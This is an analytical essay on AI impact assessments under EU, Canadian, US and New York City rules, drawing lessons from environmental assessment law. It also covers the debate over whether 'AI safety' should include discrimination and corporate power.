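Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, when they use high-risk AI. It also applies to firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first use, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The organisation must then notify the national authority that supervises the market for such systems.

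This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, welfare and policing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The assessment requirement remains despite pressure to weaken or remove it. But EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that organisations may refer to their data protection assessments for part of the content, which could narrow the exercise to data protection. A benefits agency that did this might document which records its model uses without considering whether the system could lead to evictions.

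In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment). The 2021 proposal by Leslie and colleagues had four parts. A team would first answer questions about the system's context, and the answers would automatically generate a report on which risks needed most attention. The team would then plan how to involve the people affected, assess the impacts with them, and write an assurance case, which is like an engineer's safety case but also covers goals such as fairness. The adopted method replaces the assurance case with a mitigation plan.

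Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments that automate decisions about the public to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a risk score and places the system on one of four levels. The score falls by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards. A department can therefore, in effect, substitute other safeguards for a human decision. For example, a system with a score of 58% would drop from Level III, where a person must make the final decision, to Level II, where the software may decide alone.

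The US Office of Management and Budget issued rules in April 2025 for "high-impact" federal AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer appeals. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing procedures, so it is closer to a social impact assessment than most of the others. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.

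New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is much narrower. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission a yearly audit of how often the tool selects applicants of each sex and race, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool.

| | Who must do it | Who reads it | Public? | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Article 27** | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | The market surveillance authority | Public bodies register a summary, though police and migration entries stay closed | Not by itself |
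| **HUDERIA** | Anyone who adopts it | The project team and the people it consults | No general duty | Only if a government adds that power |
| **Canada** | Federal departments automating decisions about the public | The department, the Treasury Board and the public | Yes | A high score brings stricter rules and higher-level approval |
| **US federal rules** | Federal agencies, except intelligence agencies | The agency's chief AI officer, and the budget office on request | Partly, through a yearly inventory | Yes, if the agency has not carried out the required practices or obtained a waiver |
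| **New York City** | Employers and employment agencies | Job applicants and the city's enforcement agency | A summary on the employer's website | Only if the audit or notice is missing |

Even the American rule on stopping a system mainly concerns whether the assessment gets done. An agency must stop using the system if it skips the assessment, but it may continue if it does the assessment, finds a harm and formally accepts the risk, much as it could under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969.

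### Job seekers looking for audits in New York

The most thorough compliance studies are of New York's law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

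These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. An employer with no public audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be hiding an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

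Only nine of the 386 ratios between groups' selection rates in the published audits were below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages might be far larger than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

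A later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), suggests that even some of the favourable results are unreliable. The team analysed all 116 audits it could find up to early November 2024, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B, which gives an acceptable ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their race, and ten of them passed. If all 40 belonged to group B, its pass rate would fall to 52 in 140, and the ratio to 0.74. The team found that such missing data could often hide a failure. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one, so readers could not see whether a tool had improved.

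One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply, though it used them elsewhere. It could make this change without an audit finding bias. The change may have protected applicants from a biased tool, or it may have returned them to biased interviewers whom nobody audits.

### What the city's own checks missed

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by New York State's Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the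 calls never reached the agency. Because the city relied on complaints to find violations, it was likely to find few.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities of the agency's new commissioner and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it can't by itself make the tools fairer, because the law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, though an applicant might still sue under discrimination law.

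### Federal agencies at a deadline

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers what happened next. The news site contacted 28 agencies, some of which did not reply. The responses and updated inventories offer rare evidence of systems changing status around a fixed date:

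- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
- Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development.
- The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two AI assistants.
- NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
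- Justice and Homeland Security were among the departments that had published no update. Homeland Security's uses include an app with which officers identify people by their faces.

The first two entries are the best signs that the deadline changed something, but the agencies did not publish their reasons. Readers therefore can't tell whether a use ended because an assessment found a harm, because nobody had finished the paperwork, or because the project was failing anyway. The Energy and Environmental Protection changes may have altered only a label. The agencies no longer had to meet the requirements, but the public could not tell whether the software's role had changed.

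Agencies relabel AI uses often enough to matter. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, traced the same AI uses through successive yearly inventories. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 228 were in the new high-impact category in 2025 and 44 were not. Agencies put 16 of the 44 in a category that requires a written justification and the other 28 in "not high-impact", which requires none. They gave no explanation for 18 of those 28.

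Some of these changes may have been correct, since the definition had changed and some tools might never have been the main basis for a decision. The written justifications seldom help a reader tell which changes were correct. All 32 of the Justice Department's justifications were the same sentence, which restated the official definition. One was for a commercial database search whose output the department had described identically in both years. The inventory also had two entries for a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, and only one of the two offices responsible for it classed it as high-impact.

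Even for deployed high-impact uses, the record often fell short of the first outcome. Homeland Security wrote in its entry for a résumé-screening tool already in use that potential impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank in 102 (45%) of the deployed high-impact entries, and 94 of these came from Veterans Affairs. The department later reported on 90 uses and withdrew or moved back four, which also totals 94, so the blanks were probably late paperwork at one department rather than a government-wide practice. Staff training looks worse, with an established programme for operators reported in only 18% of high-impact entries.

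### Canada's register

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% were for internal use, so many probably fall outside the rule requiring an impact assessment. The entries described technical abilities and expected savings at length but gave little information on staff training, how uncertain the outputs were, or how much freedom officials had to disagree with them.

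The register and the impact assessment are separate documents, so a thin register entry doesn't prove that the assessment was thin. But a reader who starts from the register can't trace a system's risk score to a safeguard and then to a changed decision. Testing the Canadian tool properly would mean comparing each department's first design with the one it deployed, and asking officials which questionnaire answers led to the differences.

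Researchers have no assessments completed under Article 27 to study, because the duty has not yet begun. The earlier rights assessment of Avola, the Dutch benefits tool, gives little reassurance, since it dismissed errors even though the city did not track how often they occurred.

### Obstacles inside companies

Public inventories can't show what happens between an assessor's finding and a manager's decision. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* draws on summer 2022 interviews with 30 practitioners who could describe that stage from experience. All had assessed AI systems for social and ethical risks. They worked at six companies, four of which had formal ethics review.

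Assessors' main difficulty was persuading others to act. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and research teams for papers, so both had reason to see an assessment as a delay. One research scientist imagined a product team responding to a proposed fix with "it doesn't align with how I'm being measured". Some teams skipped review when it was optional. Assessors usually worked outside the product team and could not order a change, so they had to build alliances with the engineers who could.

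Responsibility was also unclear. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset shared by several products was representative. Lack of time made problems harder to find. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for adversarial testing, and others wanted to involve affected communities but did not have time. After launch, teams had no rigorous way to discover social harms and mostly waited for users, journalists or outside auditors to report them.

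The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and recommendations, mainly from large companies in North America. People whose job is to raise problems may also overestimate how often others ignore them. But the interviewees included managers and engineers as well as ethicists, and the account explains how a company can employ skilled assessors and still launch a product unchanged.

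Later evidence is consistent with this. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues tied social evaluations to business value or regulation, and developers' reporting on several social impacts has declined since 2022. Neither finding shows how often an internal assessment changes a launch. To measure that, companies would have to record each recommendation, who accepted or rejected it, and what they then released.

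### Fifty years of environmental assessment

Environmental assessment has a much longer record. American federal agencies have had to assess their major projects since 1970, and campaigners soon began suing agencies whose assessments were poor. The Supreme Court limited what these lawsuits could win in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989), when it held that the law forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

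The Trans-Alaska pipeline, an early test of the law, shows how an assessment can change a design without changing the decision to build. The oil companies first planned to bury nearly all the pipe. Hot oil would have thawed the frozen soil around it, and the pipe could have sagged and broken. In 1970 a court halted the project, partly because the government had not written an adequate environmental statement. By the time construction started, the companies had redesigned the line so that more than half of its 800 miles ran above ground. The pipeline went ahead because Congress passed a law in 1973 that ended the environmental lawsuits.

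Only part of the redesign can be credited to the assessment. Government geologists had already been warning about the frozen soil, and the companies had their own reasons to avoid a broken pipe. But the lawsuit delayed construction while the companies could still change the plan, and officials had to describe the problem in writing for the statement.

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied how the US National Environmental Policy Act worked inside the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Environmental specialists gained influence there when outsiders could read their analysis, criticise it and go to court, because a project manager who ignored the specialists then risked losing a year to a lawsuit. The outside critics, in turn, relied on the specialists' knowledge of the project. The company assessors interviewed in 2022 often had expertise but no comparable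 outside pressure to support them.

Relabelling AI as low-impact has a counterpart in environmental law, where an agency needs a full statement only if a project's effects are significant. In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen describes how agencies avoid full statements by adding safeguards until they can declare the effects insignificant. Agencies were writing roughly 50,000 short assessments a year and about 500 full statements. If the safeguards are real, the threat of a costly assessment has improved the project, but if nobody checks them afterwards, the agency may have changed only its prediction of the effects. Similarly, if an agency has reduced the software's role in any of the 44 federal AI uses that left the top category, it should be able to say how.

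Agencies seldom go back to check their predictions. In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane and colleagues compared forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what later happened and found many too vague to test. A forecast of "some disruption to wildlife", for example, is hard to prove wrong. An AI assessment has the same weakness if it predicts "a possible risk of bias" rather than how many eligible households the model will reject.

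The comparison with environmental law has limits. An agency can change a software threshold in an afternoon, but it is almost impossible to redesign a dam once the concrete has set. Late assessment is therefore more useful for software, but a supplier can also alter a system soon after it is approved. American courts may also apply less pressure in future, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer substantially to agencies' environmental analysis.

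### Conditions that go with a changed decision

In the cases where a project did change, the assessment usually had a consequence attached. The evidence for each condition varies in quality:

| Condition | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **A deadline after which use must stop** | Federal agencies paused, retired or moved back AI uses around April 2026 | No public reasons, and every agency faced the same deadline |
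| **A test before full launch, and an official prepared to act on it** | Amsterdam ended Smart Check after its pilot | One city, with an alderman who might have stopped the project anyway |
| **Outsiders who can read the analysis and enforce the duty** | The pipeline's redesign, and Taylor's study of two agencies | American cases from a period of unusually active courts |
| **Assessors with authority inside the organisation** | Practitioners' accounts of findings they could not get others to act on | Mostly evidence of failure without it |
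| **Scope set by somebody other than the organisation under assessment** | Missing audits in New York and unexplained reclassifications in Washington | Again, no matching case of success |

The first three conditions are supported by at least one project that changed, while the last two are plausible inferences from what went wrong. An organisation could meet both of those and still ignore an assessment's findings. The conditions also tend to occur together. Amsterdam had a measurable test, political attention and an organised group of opponents, so we can't tell from that case which mattered most.

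None of this evidence compares similar projects that did and did not undergo assessment. Counting completed assessments would not fill this gap, nor would counting abandoned systems, since agencies often abandon software for other reasons, such as cost. The delay to Article 27 gives researchers until December 2027 to record what a sample of European public bodies plan to deploy, including the threshold, appeal route and supplier contract. They could then check a year later which plans had changed. Comparing these systems with similar ones outside Article 27 could show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

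## The case for one combined assessment, and the objections to each step

Even if such a study showed that assessments change what public bodies deploy, it would not settle what an assessment should contain. An agency could still put discrimination and its supplier's power in a different document from injury and death. The argument for putting them in the safety assessment has five premises:

1. Safety means freedom from losses that the people affected find unacceptable.
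2. Discrimination, unfair burdens and unaccountable power are such losses.
3. They often follow from design choices, and people can foresee them.
4. A safety analysis can trace them well enough to yield requirements.
5. Including them does not weaken the analysis of physical or catastrophic harm.

If all five premises are true, these losses belong in the assessment. The premises do not imply that one team must do all the work or reach a single verdict, so two agencies could accept them all and organise the work differently.

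### What the word "safety" covers

The British government has interpreted AI safety broadly, as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a similar definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as safety research, so studies of biased lending and of bioweapons would both count.

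Critics object that if "safety" covers every harm, the word can't guide decisions. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as saying that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and need different names. The objection is strongest when someone uses the word as a verdict. A minister who hears only that a benefits model is "unsafe" can't tell whether to turn it off tonight, change the threshold next month or renegotiate the contract.

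Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition still excludes a lot, such as research on how AI could enable new forms of political representation. This shows that the definition has limits, but not that it helps anyone decide what to do.

System safety, the engineering tradition behind STPA, offers a better reply. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and rules, so nobody can call a model safe by itself. Dobbe also points out that a system can be safe even when one part is unreliable. Weather forecasts for aircraft are often wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. An analyst who takes this view asks which losses a benefits model could cause in this agency and who could prevent them, rather than whether the model is safe in general, and each answer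 can guide a decision even if there are many.

Dobbe's brief supports the method more clearly than it supports the broad definition. Dobbe writes that the value of system safety "goes beyond safety itself" and that people have used its methods to promote fairness, justice and privacy, so fairness could be a separate goal that the same tools serve. An agency could therefore keep the word "safety" for injury and death and still trace the other losses in the same way. The choice of word matters more for research funding and policy, because the boundaries of a field affect which projects get priority and which experts officials consult, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out.

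The definition in the first premise is also too broad. Someone who claims benefits for children who don't exist would find detection unacceptable, but no assessor should treat detecting that fraud as a loss to prevent. A person has to judge which objections are legitimate, because the analysis can't determine this.

### How researchers and governments draw the boundary

AI safety research has long addressed risks other than extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for papers up to November 2023 and selected 383 from almost 2,800 candidates. They found eight types of risk, most commonly those involving noisy or unusual data. They argue that presenting AI safety as a project about existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from another direction, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt that risk resist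 safety measures altogether. They recommend a pluralistic view of AI safety that still includes existential risk.

The review supports the view that the field is broad, but most of the breadth it found is technical. The researchers searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and excluded papers whose findings applied only to one narrow use, so a study of how one city's benefits model treats claimants would probably not have qualified.

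A later count, *Whose Safety?* by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), took a narrower definition of safety from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the 4,226 papers on ethics. Part of this gap arose because the classification rules assigned most research on social bias to ethics. In a separate measure that avoids this problem, only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, even though some of the 254 showed that safety filters harm speakers of African American English.

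Governments' main joint review of the evidence has recently become narrower. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
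| **Malfunctions** | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| **Systemic risks** | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The list no longer includes bias and market concentration, the two headings closest to distributional effects and corporate power. The 2026 edition says it is meant to complement assessments that consider human rights, fairness and accountability, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. That panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

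The change looks more like a division of labour than a rejection of social concerns. Shalaleh Rismani, who led the work on using STPA for social harms, was a core writer, and Kasirzadeh was in the writing group. But a division of labour works only if somebody connects the parts. A benefits agency that reads only the safety report will find no chapter on discrimination.

### Discrimination, burdens and power as losses

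Discrimination is easiest to accept as a safety loss when it causes physical injury. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. The Edinburgh Futures Institute points out that the devices' designers failed to make them accurate for darker-skinned patients, so during the Covid pandemic they routinely failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in those patients. Even an assessor who cared only about physical injury would have needed to test the devices separately on patients with different skin tones.

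Unaccountable power is harder to fit into a combined assessment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour a broad definition of AI safety, concede that questions about power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". An analyst who agrees can still list dependence on a supplier as a hazard, because it delays the discovery of wrongly stopped payments.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson took a stronger position in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*. They wrote that unrestrained advanced digital technology serves those who seek power and profit, while human rights, justice and democracy suffer. They concluded: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too" (quoted in Albergotti). Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes the editorial as an argument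 against a narrow technical approach. At a workshop summarised by Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI institute, Lazar said that setting goals such as safety requires technical depth and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

The editorial treats harm to democracy as a safety loss in itself, which depends on the disputed definition. Lazar's point about incentives and power is the better reason to include corporate power in a safety assessment, because it doesn't rely on that definition. An assessor who ignores why a supplier skipped a test may also fail to foresee the next physical accident.

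### Which effects people can foresee

Dobbe objects to calling AI harms "unintended" just because the user meant no harm. A claimant can't know in which cases a benefits model fails. Once its developers know, they can foresee the resulting harm and should be responsible for preventing it.

Kroll and colleagues write that the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", but also that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Both statements can be true if the people who knew of the hazard could not change the design. An agency therefore needs both good forecasts and a way for warnings to reach someone who can change the design.

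Some effects appear only at scale. Suppose a council's model wrongly stops benefit payments to 50 tenants, who then pay their rent late. Local landlords hardly notice. But if a hundred councils adopt the model and 5,000 tenants pay late, some landlords may stop letting to anyone on benefits, including people the model never scored. Each council's assessor would see only 50 late payments, so only a body that oversees all the councils could find the larger effect.

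Other effects depend on politics. An agency might build a database of who lives at each address to find errors in claims. Five years later, a new government might let immigration officers search it. The designers can't predict the election, but STPA doesn't require them to. They can treat hostile use as a worst-case condition, as a nuclear engineer treats the wind, and require the agency to delete addresses after 90 days.

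That approach can't cover every political change, because no agency could list every law a future parliament might pass. It works best when the agency can act in advance, such as by not keeping the data, but it can't protect claimants from a government that halves the benefit. The third premise is therefore sound for an agency's own design choices and for some foreseeable misuse, but weak for market-wide effects and the effects of later legislation.

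### What a requirement leaves out

An analyst using STPA can include a social harm without measuring it, but must write a requirement that someone can check, such as ten days' notice before a payment stops. Some harms lose much of their meaning when the analyst turns them into such a requirement. Suppose an investigator searches a claimant's wardrobe at home for signs of an undeclared partner. The analyst records "loss of dignity" and requires investigators to telephone first. The agency could telephone before every visit and report full compliance while the visits remained just as humiliating.

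Kroll and colleagues identify two habits that make this more likely. One is a "solutionist" outlook, which treats a problem that needs continual attention as something to fix once. The other is carrying out risk-reduction rituals without asking whether they make outcomes safer. But they also describe social failures in terms of losses, hazards and controls, so they evidently think engineering language can describe at least part of a social harm. Whether it oversimplifies the rest probably depends on who writes the requirements.

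*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training AI models with human feedback, recommends that people negotiate safety criteria in the setting where they will use the system. In the home-visit example, claimants might say that the telephone call makes no difference, and that a search without specific evidence against them is degrading. Investigators would then be required to have such evidence before they visit. This requirement is as easy to check as a telephone call and addresses the harm much more directly. The analyst could also keep the claimants' own descriptions beside the words "loss of dignity", so that the official who reads the file knows what the phrase refers to.

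Negotiation doesn't provide a common scale. If the agency can afford either faster appeals or fewer home visits, STPA will produce a requirement for each but won't rank them. The fourth premise therefore holds for requirements but not for priorities, which someone with the authority has to set.

### The fear that experts will take over political questions

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, argues that campaigners against AI's social harms should be wary of the word "safety", even when a government uses it to include their concerns. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American criminal justice. In the 1940s, the Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers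 turned to modernising the police, and debated whether officials carried out arrests and imprisonment properly instead of whether there should be so many of either.

Chen expects something similar with AI. People who oppose constant data collection or the loss of workers' power may be able to argue only about audits and risk mitigation.

On this view, a broad assessment could do more damage to democracy than a narrow one. If a benefits agency assesses only the risk of physical injury, its critics can say that nobody has considered whether the state should profile poor people at all. Once the assessment has chapters on privacy, discrimination and corporate power, the agency can answer that experts have already dealt with that question. A better assessment makes this answer more convincing, although nobody elected the experts or asked them to decide the question.

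A narrow assessment would still be political. Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety already determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Experts can also advise against building a system, and Dobbe suggests that doing without general-purpose AI may be the logical choice in many safety-critical settings. But an analyst whom an agency hires to assess a model it has already bought has little incentive to give that advice.

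Voting in two stages offers better protection. Elected representatives could vote before the agency buys anything on whether to score claimants, and vote again once the assessment has shown what scoring would involve. The experts would inform both votes, but the representatives would decide. This doesn't fully answer Chen's objection, because representatives may still defer to a long report, but they would have to do so in public.

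### The case for keeping safety to severe harms

The best argument for a narrow definition of safety is that catastrophic risks need separate treatment, even if discrimination matters too. Catastrophic risks leave little room for learning from mistakes. A government can correct an unfair threshold next month and compensate the people it harmed, but it can't recall a pathogen released with a model's help. Work on these risks also needs specialists who are hard to recruit, access to secrets, and support that survives a change of government. Courts, regulators and campaigners already deal with discrimination, though imperfectly. A separate word and institution for catastrophic risks may therefore protect everyone, including the people who suffer most from discrimination.

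Albergotti adds the practical argument that the American workplace safety regulator would do its job badly if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad field would still put catastrophic risks first, but only if that work prevented the most harm. This is fair in principle, but it assumes managers can compare two very different kinds of work and will act on the comparison. A team that gets complaints about biased answers every day but has never encountered a bioweapon might easily spend its time on the complaints.

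How much these tasks compete depends on the system. A benefits agency has no weapons specialists who would be diverted from other work. The worst physical harms its model could cause come from stopped payments, which can lead claimants to become homeless or stop buying medicine, so studying who loses payments improves the analysis of physical harm. Competition is a more serious problem for a company or institute that tests general-purpose models, though some of the work overlaps even there. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in their training text. Someone who can filter out one can probably help filter out the other, but judging whether the instructions would work takes different expertise.

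Silva and Oduro report that most leading developers' safety frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, but that NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee, separate from the people who assess other risks. This shows that one framework can cover both discrimination and other safety risks, though not that the committee has changed any product.

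Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with biorisk, dangerous capabilities, scheming or keeping control of AI systems. Researchers at these conferences evidently neglected social harm without concentrating on the most frightening topics instead. But AI companies publish much of their work elsewhere, and studies of how models work internally, the largest category, may also help prevent a catastrophe.

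### The safety institutes' change of remit

A broad definition may also expose safety work to political attack. In March 2024, someone who had attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that AI safety might become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". Nelson replied that the field had always had a broad definition, and that some of its social concerns, such as fraud against older people, had bipartisan support.

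When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme, The Independent later recalled. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said its work "won't change".

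Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of the department dealt with bias. According to a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), the change also matched what the public expected of such a body. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

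The American institute also began with a broad mandate, which Albergotti described as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick presented the change as an end to "censorship and regulations".

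These events partly support the warning, because both governments dropped or disowned the social part of the remit and kept the part about weapons and cyberattacks. But their choices don't show that the social part had endangered the rest, since a government that values national security would probably have kept the weapons testing anyway.

The narrower remit did not protect the American centre's independence either. By November 2026 it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

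The British institute has done better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release, but note that it cannot legally compel a company to give it access. Legal powers and a secure leadership may protect such a body better than limiting it to a few topics.

Yudkowsky guesses that researchers on AI bias are trying to broaden the definition so that they can shut down efforts to prevent extinction. Chen fears that the same broad definition will absorb campaigns against social harm. Both concerns are mainly about who will control a combined programme, so an agency can reduce them by giving different people control over different parts of the assessment.

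### Three arrangements for one benefits system

Suppose a benefits agency suspects that its model wrongly stops payments more often for people who speak little English. To find out, it would have to record each claimant's first language. A later government could use those records to look for immigrants. The agency could organise its assessment in three ways:

| | How it handles the language records | What it gains | What it loses |
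|---|---|---|---|
| **A single combined assessment** | One team weighs fairness against privacy and proposes a solution | The team sees conflicts early and can look for a design that avoids them | One manager controls everything, and a team short of time may drop whatever is hardest to measure |
| **Separate assessments that share one map of the system** | Fairness and privacy specialists report separately, and the map shows that both reports concern the same records | Specialists keep their independence, and neither group can quietly overrule the other | Somebody else must resolve conflicts, and a mistake in the map affects every assessment |
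| **A safety assessment with fixed rights limits set from outside** | A law or regulator says what the agency may record, and the safety team works within that | The agency can't trade a right away to meet a deadline, and the public can see who set the limit | Harms without a limit get little attention, and a badly written limit can prevent useful checks |

A single team assessing both fairness and privacy has the best chance of finding a design that serves both. It might ask a few thousand claimants to volunteer their first language, run the comparison once, and delete the answers. Separate teams could each produce a sensible report, one recommending that the agency collect the data and the other that it never do so. But the combined team may also decide how much privacy a fairness check is worth, a choice nobody authorized it to make.

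Separate assessments take less time if they share a map. Suppose it takes 20 days to map who controls what in the agency, and 15 days each to analyse physical safety, fairness and privacy. A single team needs 65 days. Three teams that each draw their own map need 105 between them. If they share one map and spend ten days reconciling their findings, they need 75, only ten more than the single team. But if the shared map leaves out the people who translate for claimants, all three teams will miss them, whereas one of three separate maps might have included them. The agency could reduce this risk by letting outsiders add to the map, as the researchers did with the Dutch benefits tool.

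Without a shared map, separate assessments can all miss the same hazard. Dobbe criticises the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI because it assigned technical and non-technical questions to separate working groups, although many hazards come from the interaction between the two. Regulation in Britain has a similar weakness. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that many regulators each deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so people who are harmed may have no way to get redress. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

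Fixed limits on the agency's conduct answer part of Chen's objection, because a legislature can set them after a public debate. But a law against recording claimants' first language, which would protect immigrants from a hostile government, would also stop the agency from finding out whether its model treats them unfairly. And if no limit mentions people without savings, the safety team may never ask how many of them lose their homes.

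An agency can combine these arrangements. A legislature could set a few limits on conduct, with an exception for small, temporary fairness checks, and a single team could assess everything else. That would suit a benefits agency, because its physical and social harms mostly come from the same stopped payments. A developer of general-purpose models has more reason to keep separate teams with a shared map, because it needs its weapons specialists to continue working on weapons. In either case, someone outside the assessment team should settle any remaining conflicts and publish the reasons.
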